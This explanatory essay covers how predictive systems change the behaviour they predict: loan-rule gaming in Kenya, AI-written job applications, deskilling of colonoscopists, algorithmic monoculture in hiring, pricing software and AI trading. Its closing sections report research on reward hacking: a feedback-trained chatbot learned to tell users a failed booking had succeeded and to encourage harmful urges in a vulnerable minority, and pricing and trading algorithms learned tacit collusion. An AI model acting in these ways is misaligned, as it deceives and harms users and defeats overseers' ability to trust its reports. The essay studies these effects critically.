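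A bank that expects applicants to game its rule perfectly sets the harshest rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the best rule under this assumption imposes at least as much "social burden", their measure of how hard a rule is on qualified people, as the best rule under a broad class of other assumptions. If applicants in fact hardly react, a bank that asks for 60 turns away good customers to prevent gaming that rarely happens.

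Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Some people then overshoot the threshold and others fall short, which fills in the gap below it. Stable rules exist again, and the best threshold is less strict. To use this model, though, an institution must find out how much people misjudge the rule and how hard it is for them to change.

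### Measuring gaming in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) measured those costs directly, in what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand manipulation. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base loan sizes on how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. They mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions and then took $30,000 in a day.

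The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead. In some weeks, people got a flat payment whatever they did, to measure their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change it.

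The robust rule is based on a model in which people weigh what a rule pays them against the cost of changing their behaviour. If a rule pays w for each extra unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², the person gains wd − ½cd², which is highest when d = w/c. People therefore change a behaviour more when the rule pays more for it and less when it is hard to change. Sending texts was so much easier to change than making calls that the same payment would shift texts about 14 times as much. An ordinary rule uses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, while the robust rule uses the weights that will fit best after everyone has shifted by w/c, so it relies less on behaviours that are easy to fake. People also differed a good deal in how easily they could game a rule, which adds noise that the robust rule has to allow for.

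In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that someone was, say, a high earner or intelligent. Chance decided whether the app used an ordinary rule or a robust one, and whether people saw the formula. The researchers already knew each person's real characteristics, mostly from a survey, so they could compare what the app paid with what it should have paid. The typical errors, across all the characteristics, were:

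| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary rule did better in the backtest, but once people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower. Showing people the formula raised the error by 23% under the ordinary rule, but by only 9.3% when combined with a switch to the robust rule. When the formula was secret, the two rules did about equally well, partly because people who had to guess it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

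The result holds for the average over all the characteristics, but for income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between people in income and intelligence, so the experiment is better evidence about gaming than about how well such apps can judge people. It also tested only gaming, because a week of extra phone calls doesn't change a person's income or intelligence.

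Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual alternative of repeatedly retraining an ordinary rule. After about four rounds it did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. The rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than if nobody had retrained it.

### Job applications after language models

A robust rule has to rely on some behaviour that is still hard to fake. In the loan example, if raising the score by one point cost $1 instead of $10, every applicant could afford a score of 100, and no threshold would separate good borrowers from bad ones. Language models have similarly made good cover letters easy to produce, so the letters are less useful for telling job applicants apart.

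Writing a letter for one particular job used to take time, and good workers found it easier or more worthwhile to do. Employers could therefore learn something from the letter even if the job involved no writing. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied these signals on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short coding jobs. Before language models, an application tailored one standard deviation more than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

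After language models spread, employers valued tailored applications much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. In it, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation covers the worst case, uses data that predate language models, and leaves out anything employers might do to replace the lost signal, such as setting a test.

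In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what employers on the same website actually did after it launched the tool in April 2023, using data on more than five million applications for web-programming and marketing jobs. The link between tailoring an application and getting a reply fell by 52%, mostly in the first month, and it fell further among experienced employers. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores from past jobs, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in how many people were hired, how much they were paid, or how many jobs they finished. The result is preliminary, by their own description, and their data end after five months, but it suggests that employers coped better than the simulation implies.

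Both studies cover short online jobs, so they don't show how well a cover letter predicts performance in a permanent post in 2026. Pressure on ordinary employers has grown, though. LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and many people blame AI for much of the rise. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 laboratory study by Cowgill and others that found applicants' use of generative AI can make screening less accurate.

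Employers increasingly use language models to read applications too, and these models may favour text like their own. In 2025 Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang tested this by simulating hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the same model used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A screening score can therefore depend partly on which software an applicant used, and if many employers use the same model, the same people may lose out at all of them.

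An employer who trained a screening model on applications from 2021 could get an excellent backtest, because tailored letters predicted good work that year. The backtest would not show that the letters had since stopped predicting it. Human recruiters face the same problem, but the experienced ones on Freelancer.com changed what they looked for on their own within weeks.

### When people learn their score

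In all these cases, people try to get a better score. They may also react to a score they have already received, when they have nothing left to gain from changing it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people who played borrowers in an online game. An investor could keep ten units of money or give them to the borrower, which tripled them to 30. The borrower then chose how much to return, with no penalty for keeping everything. Some borrowers learned that an algorithm had used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than ten units, and that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding.

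Without any prediction, borrowers returned 12.15 units on average. They returned 13.45 if the algorithm predicted they would be generous, and 9.13 if it predicted they would be selfish and the investor trusted them anyway. Each borrower made a choice for both predictions before learning the real one, so the difference can't be due to the algorithm picking out different kinds of people.

Almost all of the effect came from wrong predictions. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate how generous each person normally was. Generous people whom the algorithm labelled selfish cut their repayment from 13.73 to 9.49. Selfish people whom it labelled generous raised theirs from 9.41 to 12.46. Correct predictions made no significant difference. As people moved towards their wrong scores, the algorithm's measured accuracy rose by 19.4%, although it had no new information about anyone.

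This seems to happen partly because people infer from a score what others expect of them. Borrowers who got the selfish prediction thought that the investor expected much less back. They returned 10.45 when they believed that the investor had not seen the prediction, and even less when they knew that the investor had overruled the algorithm. When the investor overruled a selfish prediction from human experts, the effect was much weaker and borrowers returned 12.03, perhaps because they saw overruling an expert as a greater act of trust.

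Human intervention can seem to lower accuracy because of losses that the algorithm helped to cause. Investors who overruled the algorithm got back 9.13 units on average, which was a loss, but the same borrowers would have returned about 12 units if nobody had shown them a score. A manager who compared the overruled cases with the algorithm's predictions would miss this effect and blame the investors.

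The stakes were tiny, at ten cents a unit, and the players met only once. Real borrowers have contracts and reputations to think about, so disclosing a credit score probably affects them less. The experiment also doesn't justify keeping scores secret, because people can't challenge a wrong score they never see.

### How human skill changes

Decision value is measured against an alternative, which in the accuracy argument is usually a human expert. But experts who work with AI every day may become less skilled than they were when they were first tested.

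The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

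The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the study couldn't adjust for. It covered only 19 doctors, all very experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they had got used to the software pointing things out. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much while it lasted.

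A later experiment used random assignment, but it studied learning a skill instead of losing one. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported on 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. One session is weak evidence about a whole career, but the result suggests that even if today's experts keep their skills, their successors may never acquire them. That problem would develop more slowly than the one in Poland.

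AI can also make people better at their work. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional Go players made better moves after Go programs became stronger than any human. The players could study the programs' moves at home but had to play their matches without help. The doctors in Poland had the software's help during the task, which may be why they got worse.

The Polish figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the same doctors working without AI in the same months, so the software seems to help. But it was 3.1 points lower than the centres' rate before the software arrived. If the AI caused the doctors' own performance to fall, the first comparison counts making up part of that loss as a benefit of the software.

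A comparison from before adoption has the opposite fault when a hospital uses it to plan for a breakdown. A manager who relied on the old figure would expect doctors to find adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients if the software failed, but going by the later figure, they would find them in 224. Similarly, the power to switch off an automated system is less useful to the people monitoring it if nobody on the staff can still do the work well.

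## What changes when a whole market or sector uses the same systems

Institutions often try a new system on a small scale before everyone adopts it. The colonoscopy study covered four Polish centres, and the Kenyan experiment involved about 1,500 people. A system that did well in a pilot can do badly in general use, for two reasons. Once it has many users, its decisions can change traffic, prices or hiring across a whole market. And people who used to decide differently from each other now make the same decisions, including the same mistakes.

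Suppose 1,000 people drive to work in a town each morning, 900 by the motorway and 100 by a side road. Both roads get slower as they fill up:

- The motorway takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 30 cars.
- The side road takes 15 minutes, plus one minute for every 20 cars.

The motorway therefore takes 40 minutes and the side road 20, so a navigation app advises motorway drivers to switch to the side road.

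| Motorway drivers who follow the advice | Motorway | Side road | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 20 min | 38 min |
| 10 | 39.7 min | 20.5 min | 37.6 min |
| 240 | 32 min | 32 min | 32 min |
| 900 | 10 min (empty) | 65 min | 65 min |

In a pilot with ten drivers, the app almost halves their journey time. If all 900 motorway drivers follow the same advice, their journey goes from 40 minutes to 65. Because the motorway is then empty, the app may send everyone there the next morning. That journey takes 43 minutes, and the side road looks fastest again. The advice would switch between the two roads indefinitely, as the retrained forecasts alternated between 0.2 and 0.8.

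Journeys in the table are shortest when 240 drivers switch, and even an app with many users could arrange that by giving different drivers different advice. It would have to allow for its own effect on traffic, which a comparison of ten users with ten non-users does not reveal. A trial could detect that effect only by giving the app to whole towns instead of individual drivers.

### How much one firm can change

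Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does under the firm's current algorithm, z_f(u) is what the same person would do under another algorithm f, and dist measures the difference between the two. E averages over chance, the sum covers all N people, and the maximum covers all the algorithms the firm could deploy. P is therefore the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In the navigation example, dist is 1 for each driver who would take a different road and 0 for everyone else. P is 0.01 if ten of the 1,000 drivers use the app and do as it says, and 1 if all of them do.

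Nobody can test every possible algorithm, but testing just one gives a minimum for P. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) did this for web search in a field experiment. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that arranged their results at random for each of about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had ads or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but the participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

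These percentages are relative to the usual number of clicks. If the top result normally got 40 clicks in every 100 searches, it would lose about 17 of them, so P would be at least 0.17. The participants may not be typical of the public, but the arrangement was assigned at random, so it must have caused the drop. A search engine that used clicks to check its ranking would therefore be partly measuring the ranking's own effect on clicks.

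Hardt and his co-authors also modeled how competition affects this power. In the loan example from the previous section, applicants would pay $10 a point for up to ten points, because a loan was worth $105 to them. If another lender offered everyone a loan worth $65, the first bank's loan would be worth only $40 more, and nobody would buy more than four points. In their model, P falls to zero when two lenders offer identical loans. A lender that tightens its rule loses its applicants to the other, and one that loosens its rule loses money, so neither can change what applicants do.

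This result applies to each firm separately. Many weak firms can still have a large effect together, as the two agencies did in the default example. Hardt and colleagues proved that as the number of similar firms grows and each one's influence shrinks, the market approaches a performatively stable point. In the default example, half of the borrowers defaulted at that point.

They also point out that firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly, and suggest that having the same owners might lead firms to collude. Firms that buy the same model from the same supplier could produce a similar effect without any agreement.

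### Two employers and one algorithm

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop variety. People usually worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also lead to worse decisions under ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

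In an invented example that uses their set-up, two employers each want to hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two equally poor. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. An employer can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a supplier that sells the same one to everybody.

| Where the ranking puts the excellent candidate | Employer's own ranking | Algorithm's ranking |
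|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Last | 20% | 20% |

The algorithm is clearly better for an employer who uses it alone. Now compare what happens when both employers use the same method.

If both employers rely on their own judgement, the first hires the excellent candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, she and one other candidate are still available. The second employer hires her if it ranks her above the other candidate, which happens 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). The chance that one of them hires her is therefore 50% + 50% × 65%, or 82.5%.

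If two employers each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent, using the same algorithm can make them less likely to hire her. They hire the top two people on the same list, so she misses out whenever she is last, and her chance of being hired is 80%. In 1,000 such rounds, the employers would hire 800 excellent people using the algorithm and 825 using their own judgement, even though the algorithm is more accurate. Sharing a list leads to fewer excellent hires because the second employer no longer has an independent opinion that could correct some of the first one's mistakes.

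Yet neither employer has a reason to give the algorithm up. Each one's chance of getting the excellent candidate is:

| | Other employer uses its own judgement | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own judgement | 41.25% | 38% |
| Uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both end up with 40% instead of 41.25%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic theory, in which a new road makes every journey longer because each driver has a selfish reason to take it. If only one employer tested the algorithm, the pilot would look like a success because that employer's chance would rise from 41.25% to 47.5%.

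Their theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, the employer who chooses second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking. Under those conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both employers will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the employers, sharing it is an improvement. In the example, a list that put the excellent candidate last only 10% of the time would get her hired 90% of the time.

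The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one of their examples, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both employers had used human judgement. In another, with three employers, the loss is about 0.2%. The conditions for a loss also don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference, and in another it can help when there are 15 candidates.

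Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on the damage for any number of employers and algorithms. When each employer chooses whose advice to use, the hires are worth at least half as much in total as they would be under the best possible set of choices. The proof divides the people hired under the best choices into two groups, according to whether someone has already hired them, under the employers' actual choices, before the turn of the employer that would have hired them. If the people already hired make up at least half of the total value, the actual choices have captured that half. Otherwise, at least half was still available, and employers could have got it by switching to the advice they would use under the best choices. Since no employer wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

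The three describe this guarantee as reassuring, but it is weak because it still allows half of the value to be lost. It also assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the advice is systematically biased against some good candidates, the limit on the loss weakens, and with enough bias there is no limit.

### Do current models make the same mistakes?

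Employers who buy from different suppliers may still end up with a monoculture, because the suppliers may train similar models on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

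Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests this is because the models share training data and learn similar habits from training on human feedback. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to some questions during training.

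The correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because forecasters who face the same uncertain world will always share some errors. Two people who had never met but answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise both.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a general version of this objection. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 60% of them right. The models would then agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard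 ones, or 76% overall, even if their mistakes on the hard questions were independent.

Every employer may reject the same applicant because their models had the same training data or because her application was hard to judge. The cause makes no difference to her, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If hard cases also mislead human recruiters, bringing those recruiters back won't supply the independent judgement that the two-employer example relies on.

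Field data on shared screening are starting to appear. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one supplier, which the researchers identify as pymetrics in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening put their group at a disadvantage by the standards of US employment discrimination rules. The records show that one supplier can bring the same kind of disadvantage to many employers at once. They are less useful for measuring how often people are rejected everywhere they apply, because with an average of only 1.3 applications per person, at least two thirds of the applicants must have applied just once.

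### House prices

Widely used predictions can also change market prices. The property website Zillow publishes automatic estimates of the value of most American homes, and both sellers and buyers look at them. In a 2022 working paper based on sales in three American cities, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu found a feedback loop in which asking prices and sale prices moved with Zillow's estimate, and the estimate moved with the asking price.

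Published estimates of house prices can influence what houses sell for, which makes it hard to check how accurate the estimates are. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody had published an estimate, and a website estimates $420,000. If the estimate persuades the seller and the buyer to settle halfway between those figures, the house sells for $410,000. The website's recorded error is then $10,000, although its estimate was $20,000 more than the house would have sold for without it. The sale also becomes evidence about what similar houses nearby are worth.

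The estimates may still do more good than harm. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* fitted an economic model to American sales data and concluded that both buyers and sellers gain on average. A seller who is more certain of a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it. Although the estimates were less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, buyers and sellers there gained more than those in rich ones because they had less information to start with. These results depend on the model of how people bargain, so the evidence for them is less direct than the evidence that the estimates move prices.

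### Petrol prices

The best field evidence that a pilot can miss a market-wide effect comes from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely around 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu compared stations' profit margins before and after they adopted the software. Margins rose by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

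An oil company that tried the software at one of a town's two stations would therefore have seen no change in the margin. Better demand forecasting doesn't seem to explain the rise, because it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. Margins also started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other. The price of petrol rose by much less than 28%, because the margin is only a small part of it.

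An important weakness of the study is that the researchers had to infer which stations bought the software, because there is no public record of this. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopted the software may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers tried to allow for this by using the decisions of each brand's head office.

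In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete by setting prices in a simulated market. The algorithms were not told to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices. They learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war that made the cut unprofitable. The German data suggest that the stations' software learned something similar, but nobody has inspected it to check.

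### Financial markets

The stock market crash of 1987 was much like the navigation example. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell to limit their losses. This works for one investor, who can count on others to buy. That October, so many investors used it at once that their sales pushed prices down further, which led them to sell more. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Economists still argue about how much portfolio insurance contributed, but few doubt that it made the fall worse.

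Since then, algorithms have mostly made ordinary trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated how it published price quotes, at different times for different shares, which made trading by algorithm easier. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered introduction to study the effect, and found that for the shares of large companies, trading costs fell and quoted prices contained more information. These field data are good evidence about calm markets but weak evidence about crashes. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

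Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, expects both tendencies to continue. He theorizes that prices will increasingly reflect how the dominant algorithms interpret the news. Markets may therefore absorb information faster, but may also become more crowded and more exposed to failures that many models share.

Much of the recent work on AI traders relies on simulation. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which AI speculators had private information about an asset's value. Without being told to cooperate, the programs learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. This made all of them more money, but it also meant that prices reflected less of their private information.

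Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes a more recent study from the same group. Dou and Goldstein examine how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because prices have been rising. In the classic version, known as pump and dump, speculators buy together to push the price up and then sell to investors who follow the trend. If many programs each do a little of the buying, none is large enough to stand out as the manipulator. The research is not evidence that any AI speculators have done this.

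The type of AI seems to matter. In a 2025 working paper for the European Central Bank, Kartik Anand and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms coordinated with each other more than language models did. The language models' behavior was more varied and less predictable.

### Brunnermeier's warning

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier presented *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI traders will create "asymmetric understanding". He means that they will be able to predict how people and central banks react, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, but people won't be able to predict or interpret what the AI traders do.

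Markets could become less stable if traders can't tell why AI systems are selling. Suppose the price of a bond suddenly drops. A human trader who knows that a pension fund is selling because it needs cash will buy, which helps stop the fall. If the seller is an AI system whose reasons nobody can reconstruct, she can't tell whether the sale reflects bad news about the bond, so she stays out and the price falls further. Brunnermeier thinks people will also find it harder to learn from prices, since that requires some idea of why others are trading.

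He calls the paper speculative, says it concentrates on extreme cases, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the dangers. Ann Saphir described it in a news report as heavy on philosophy and mostly free of the equations usual at Jackson Hole. The paper is best read as a theory of what might go wrong, and it does not estimate how likely that is.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, a reply given at the same meeting, the economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether people are any easier to explain or trust than AI. Finance already has ways to deal with traders nobody fully understands, such as requiring collateral and limiting how much they can borrow. Rajan adds that people will have their own AI to help them, and that AI might keep buying when human traders panic.

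Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may instead be AI systems all acting alike, as investors did in 1987, but he doubts that they will. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because two models can describe a company in different words and still both decide to sell its shares. The forecasting test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is closer to what traders do, and the models' errors in that test were strongly correlated, although part of that correlation would arise between any forecasters.

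### The case for a human fallback

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide financial markets in two. AI systems would dominate a fast market, and people could trade on their own terms in a slower market for simple orders. If AI trading broke down, business could move to the slower market. He compares the division to a ship's watertight compartments, which are inconvenient every day but stop one leak from sinking the ship.

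He thinks that the more obvious safeguards will be less useful. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall and give people time to work out what is happening. AI traders could learn to exploit these rules, for example by triggering a halt to shut out their rivals. A "kill switch" that turned off all AI trading might cause more chaos than it prevented. Algorithms now make most of the standing offers to buy and sell, and without them there might be nobody to trade with. Regulators could use the switch more safely if a separate human market were in place.

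Another option is to require a person to approve any trade above a certain size. Brunnermeier sees two problems with this. If people have to approve too many trades, they stop reading them and click "yes". And if nobody can understand why the AI proposed a trade, the person who approves it takes on legal responsibility without gaining real control.

He also suggests that regulators make AI traders less alike by requiring firms to use different kinds of AI, which would make it harder for the systems to coordinate. Regulators could also add a scenario to banks' existing stress tests in which a widely used AI model fails or its developer suddenly withdraws it. Banks would have to show that they could switch to another model and keep running. Unlike dividing the market, this test would be useful even if AI traders turned out to be no harder to understand than human ones.

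A human fallback works only if the people in it still know how to trade. Brunnermeier argues that a separate market for human traders would maintain their skills, but he accepts that dividing a market makes it less efficient in normal times. Anyone who could get a better price in the fast market would have a reason to trade there, so the human market might be nearly empty when it was needed.

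## When a system can raise its score by changing people

The pricing programs in Calvano's simulated market learned to influence their rivals because doing so earned more money. A system scored on people's reactions can similarly learn to change people because doing so raises its score, even if its developers never intended it.

Suppose a news app shows each reader one story a day, either a calm report or an angry opinion piece. A new reader opens 50% of the calm reports and 40% of the angry pieces. But each angry piece shown raises the reader's chance of opening the next one by four percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. Over 30 days, showing only calm reports gets an average of 15 opens per reader, while showing only angry pieces gets 21.8.

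The calm version would score better on records of new readers, but a developer who compares the monthly totals will keep the angry one. This selection process rewards steering even if nobody decides to make readers angrier, because some versions of the app change their readers in ways that raise the score, and the developer keeps the versions that score best.

Training on users' ratings can also lead chatbots to raise their scores by changing people. Developers collect the ratings, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that if people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this association and training amplifies it, whether or not the answers are true. Such flattery may only exploit people's existing preference for agreement,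 but it can also change them, for example by making someone more certain of a false belief.

Influencing people in these ways differs from tampering with the scoring record, in which a system would alter the stored ratings without changing the people.

### When training rewards influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a system to take such an opportunity. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. The program can therefore improve its score in the next round by making a bad forecast in this one.

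Programs trained in the usual way, with a correction after each round, kept forecasting close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad forecast. The measure of error had not changed, but the selection step favoured copies that had made their own later forecasts easier.

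Ordinary training did not always prevent this either. In a second test, a program that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. But in three of five runs, the standard Q-learning algorithm settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even without a selection step. The program seldom changed its choice, so it usually cooperated again after cooperating, and the algorithm credited the points from the previous round's cooperation to the current choice.

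Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they caused less, so a test on a weak system could be falsely reassuring.

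The researchers used tiny networks in a world they had set up so that recommendations change people. The results show what selection can do when such an effect exists, but not how large the effect is in real life. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other routes to the same behaviour. A capable model might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, or learn from historical data and then behave differently once its forecasts can affect the outcome. Developers of current chatbots train them on users' reactions and choose between versions by testing them on users, so the conditions Krueger and colleagues studied are now common.

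### Do recommender systems change preferences?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cited earlier experiments in which online content changed people's behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. But they said that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence recommenders have in practice.

The best-known null result came a year later. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

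A newer experiment, reported in 2025 by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, did find an effect. The researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

The studies are compatible, because Piccardi's team changed people's exposure to one kind of post and Guess's team changed the whole feed. Like a navigation pilot with ten drivers, Guess's study could not show what would happen if everyone switched, because participants' friends, and the politicians and newspapers they followed, still used a platform where the algorithm determined what spread. Both experiments measured political attitudes over a short period. Neither tested whether a recommender trained to get clicks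 shifts people's tastes towards whatever makes them click more, which remains an open question for real recommenders.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on chatbots, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that got good ratings and less likely to give the kinds that got bad ones.

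In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but users could not see the failure. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage those urges because users gave it good ratings for doing so.

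Most real users would probably not reward that, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a group of users in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice gets 98 approvals, while giving those two encouragement instead gets 100. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for treating even two users in 100 differently, and an analyst who watched the average approval rate would see a small improvement.

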